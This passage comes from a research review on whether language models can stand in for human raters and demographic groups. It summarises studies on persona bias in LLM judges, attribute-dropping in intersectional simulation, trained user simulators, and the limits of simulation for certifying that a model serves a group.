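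Wang and colleagues found little misportrayal when models from 2023 judged whether a message was toxic. More recent evidence on such judgements is less reassuring. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate the offensiveness, politeness and intimacy of texts that people had already rated. They compared each model's ratings with those of a demographic group, first without giving the model a profile of that group and then with one.

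On average, profiles made little difference to instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. But they moved these models' ratings slightly closer to those of White people and men, and further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. The table shows why, using offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Group's actual difference from the average rating | Change in the models' ratings when given the profile |
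|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than the average rater did, but giving the models a Black rater's profile exaggerated the difference by about half. Women hardly differed from the average, yet a woman's profile also raised the models' ratings. The worst result was for Black women, whose profile lowered the match with their real ratings by 0.087, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Each text had only about six raters, so a group's ratings of a single text are very uncertain, but the pattern held under checks designed to rule out this uncertainty as the cause.

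A better match after adding a profile can also be misleading. The models underestimated how polite people would find the emails, so the match improved when most profiles raised the models' ratings. But fewer than half of the profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group differed from the average.

Without a profile, a judge still isn't neutral. Most of the models tested this way matched White raters better than Black or Asian ones, and every model was closest to college graduates when averaged over the three tasks. Treating a language model as the average human is one of the errors described in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*.

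### Flattening and caricature in the same models

Whether a model flattens groups or caricatures them can depend on the prompt, as Chae and colleagues found with both a personality test and survey questions. Detailed personas kept 31% to 59% of the real differences between countries, while country-only prompts inflated them to between 265% and 501% of their real size. Longer descriptions can also caricature people. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Venkit, Li and colleagues audited 1,512 personas written by three language models. The personas emphasised race and used culturally coded language more than people did in their own accounts.

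Combining identities causes another kind of flattening. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, had eight models predict the survey answers of Americans described by one, two or three attributes. Among real people, the effects of these attributes roughly add up. If Black people and Republicans each differ from the population, Black Republicans differ by about the sum of those two differences.

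The models mostly behaved as if they had been given only one of the attributes. In 75% to 82% of cases, a model's errors for a pair of attributes were closer to its errors for one of them than to the sum of its errors for both. Because of noise, this would happen about 40% of the time even if the errors added perfectly. The dropped attributes were disproportionately race and religion, which most strongly influence real opinions in these surveys.

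GPT-5.5's errors were about a third smaller than GPT-4o-mini's, but it dropped attributes just as often. Telling models to consider both identities did not help either. For now, losing an attribute reduces accuracy only slightly, because the models' errors about single attributes are larger. The loss matters more when evaluating how a model serves Black Republicans in particular, since the simulated answers may represent Republicans in general.

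### Simulators trained on real behaviour

A person's past choices show their preferences more directly than a profile does. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, gave language models up to eight of a rater's earlier judgements and had them predict whether the rater's new verdicts would be A, B or neutral. The best general setup, which also included the rater's spoken reasons, raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% for harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% for helpfulness.

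Some of this gain is specific to the rater, since examples from the right rater worked better than examples from someone else. But overall, the method did not clearly beat always predicting the rater's most common verdict. When a rater disagreed with the majority, the simulation was right only 36% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Raters who often disagreed with others were also the hardest to simulate. Simulation is therefore least reliable for people with minority views, whom pooled training is also most likely to miss.

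Training a simulator on real conversations can make it much more realistic than prompting an assistant to play a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models trained to act as users behaved more like people than role-playing assistants did. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) found that fine-tuned models with at most a billion parameters could simulate customers well, while conversations from a prompted GPT-4o-mini scored very low for realism. *HumanLM* (2026), which trains a simulator to infer a user's beliefs and emotions before replying, improved on the best alternative by 16.3%, as judged by a language model. It also ranked first for similarity to people's real responses in a study with 111 participants.

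How realistic a simulated user is affects an evaluation's conclusions. *AutoSim* (2026) tests conversational search systems. Where real users found no relevant passage, a prompted simulator found one on 57% of turns, so it overestimated how well the system served them. Fine-tuning the simulator made its estimate more accurate, and an automatic classifier could no longer tell its sessions from real ones. AutoSim also ranked search systems much as expert assessors did, even without its persona, so a simulator can rank systems correctly without representing anyone in particular.

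These studies test whether a simulator behaves like a user or like a specific person with a record of past behaviour, but not whether a simulated Chilean or older woman shares the preferences of real members of those groups. Fine-tuning on members' own conversations might produce those preferences, but it requires data from the group, and researchers often turn to simulation because they have little.

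### Screening methods and certifying service

Simulated judgements are a defensible way to screen methods. They can reveal broken answers, test whether a model follows a stated preference and eliminate candidates that are far behind the rest. Several different simulators are better than one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants with simulated users and then tested them with people. Simulators not used in an assistant's training exposed the same weakness in generalising as the human test, much as a held-out reward model can expose reward hacking. *PRISM-X* recommends randomising the order of answers, basing some conversations on current news and matching how real people write. Wang and colleagues accept simulation as a supplement, for instance in pilot studies or where the material would distress participants.

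Screening can tolerate random errors. Suppose 60% of a group prefers an adapted model, and a simulator matches each member's choice 61% of the time, whichever model they prefer. The simulator will then pick the adapted model in about 52% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.61 + 0.4 × 0.39). The adapted model still leads, though by less, and extra simulated comparisons can easily confirm the lead.

More simulated comparisons can't correct a bias in the simulation. If only 48% of the group prefers the adapted model but a stereotype raises the simulated figure to 52%, then 10,000 simulated comparisons will give a margin of error of one point around the incorrect 52%. So simulated users can't establish that a model serves a group, how much the group benefits or which of two close models is better. Raters who apply an assigned preference can't either, because they can confirm that an answer is concise but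 not that the group wants concise answers.

Simulation is most tempting for small groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos point out that one wave of a large American survey includes roughly thirty Black Republicans, while a language model can cheaply supply a thousand simulated ones. Those simulated answers contain no new information from real Black Republicans. An evaluator could instead use simulation to narrow many settings down to two or three, then ask the thirty real people to compare those with the pooled model.
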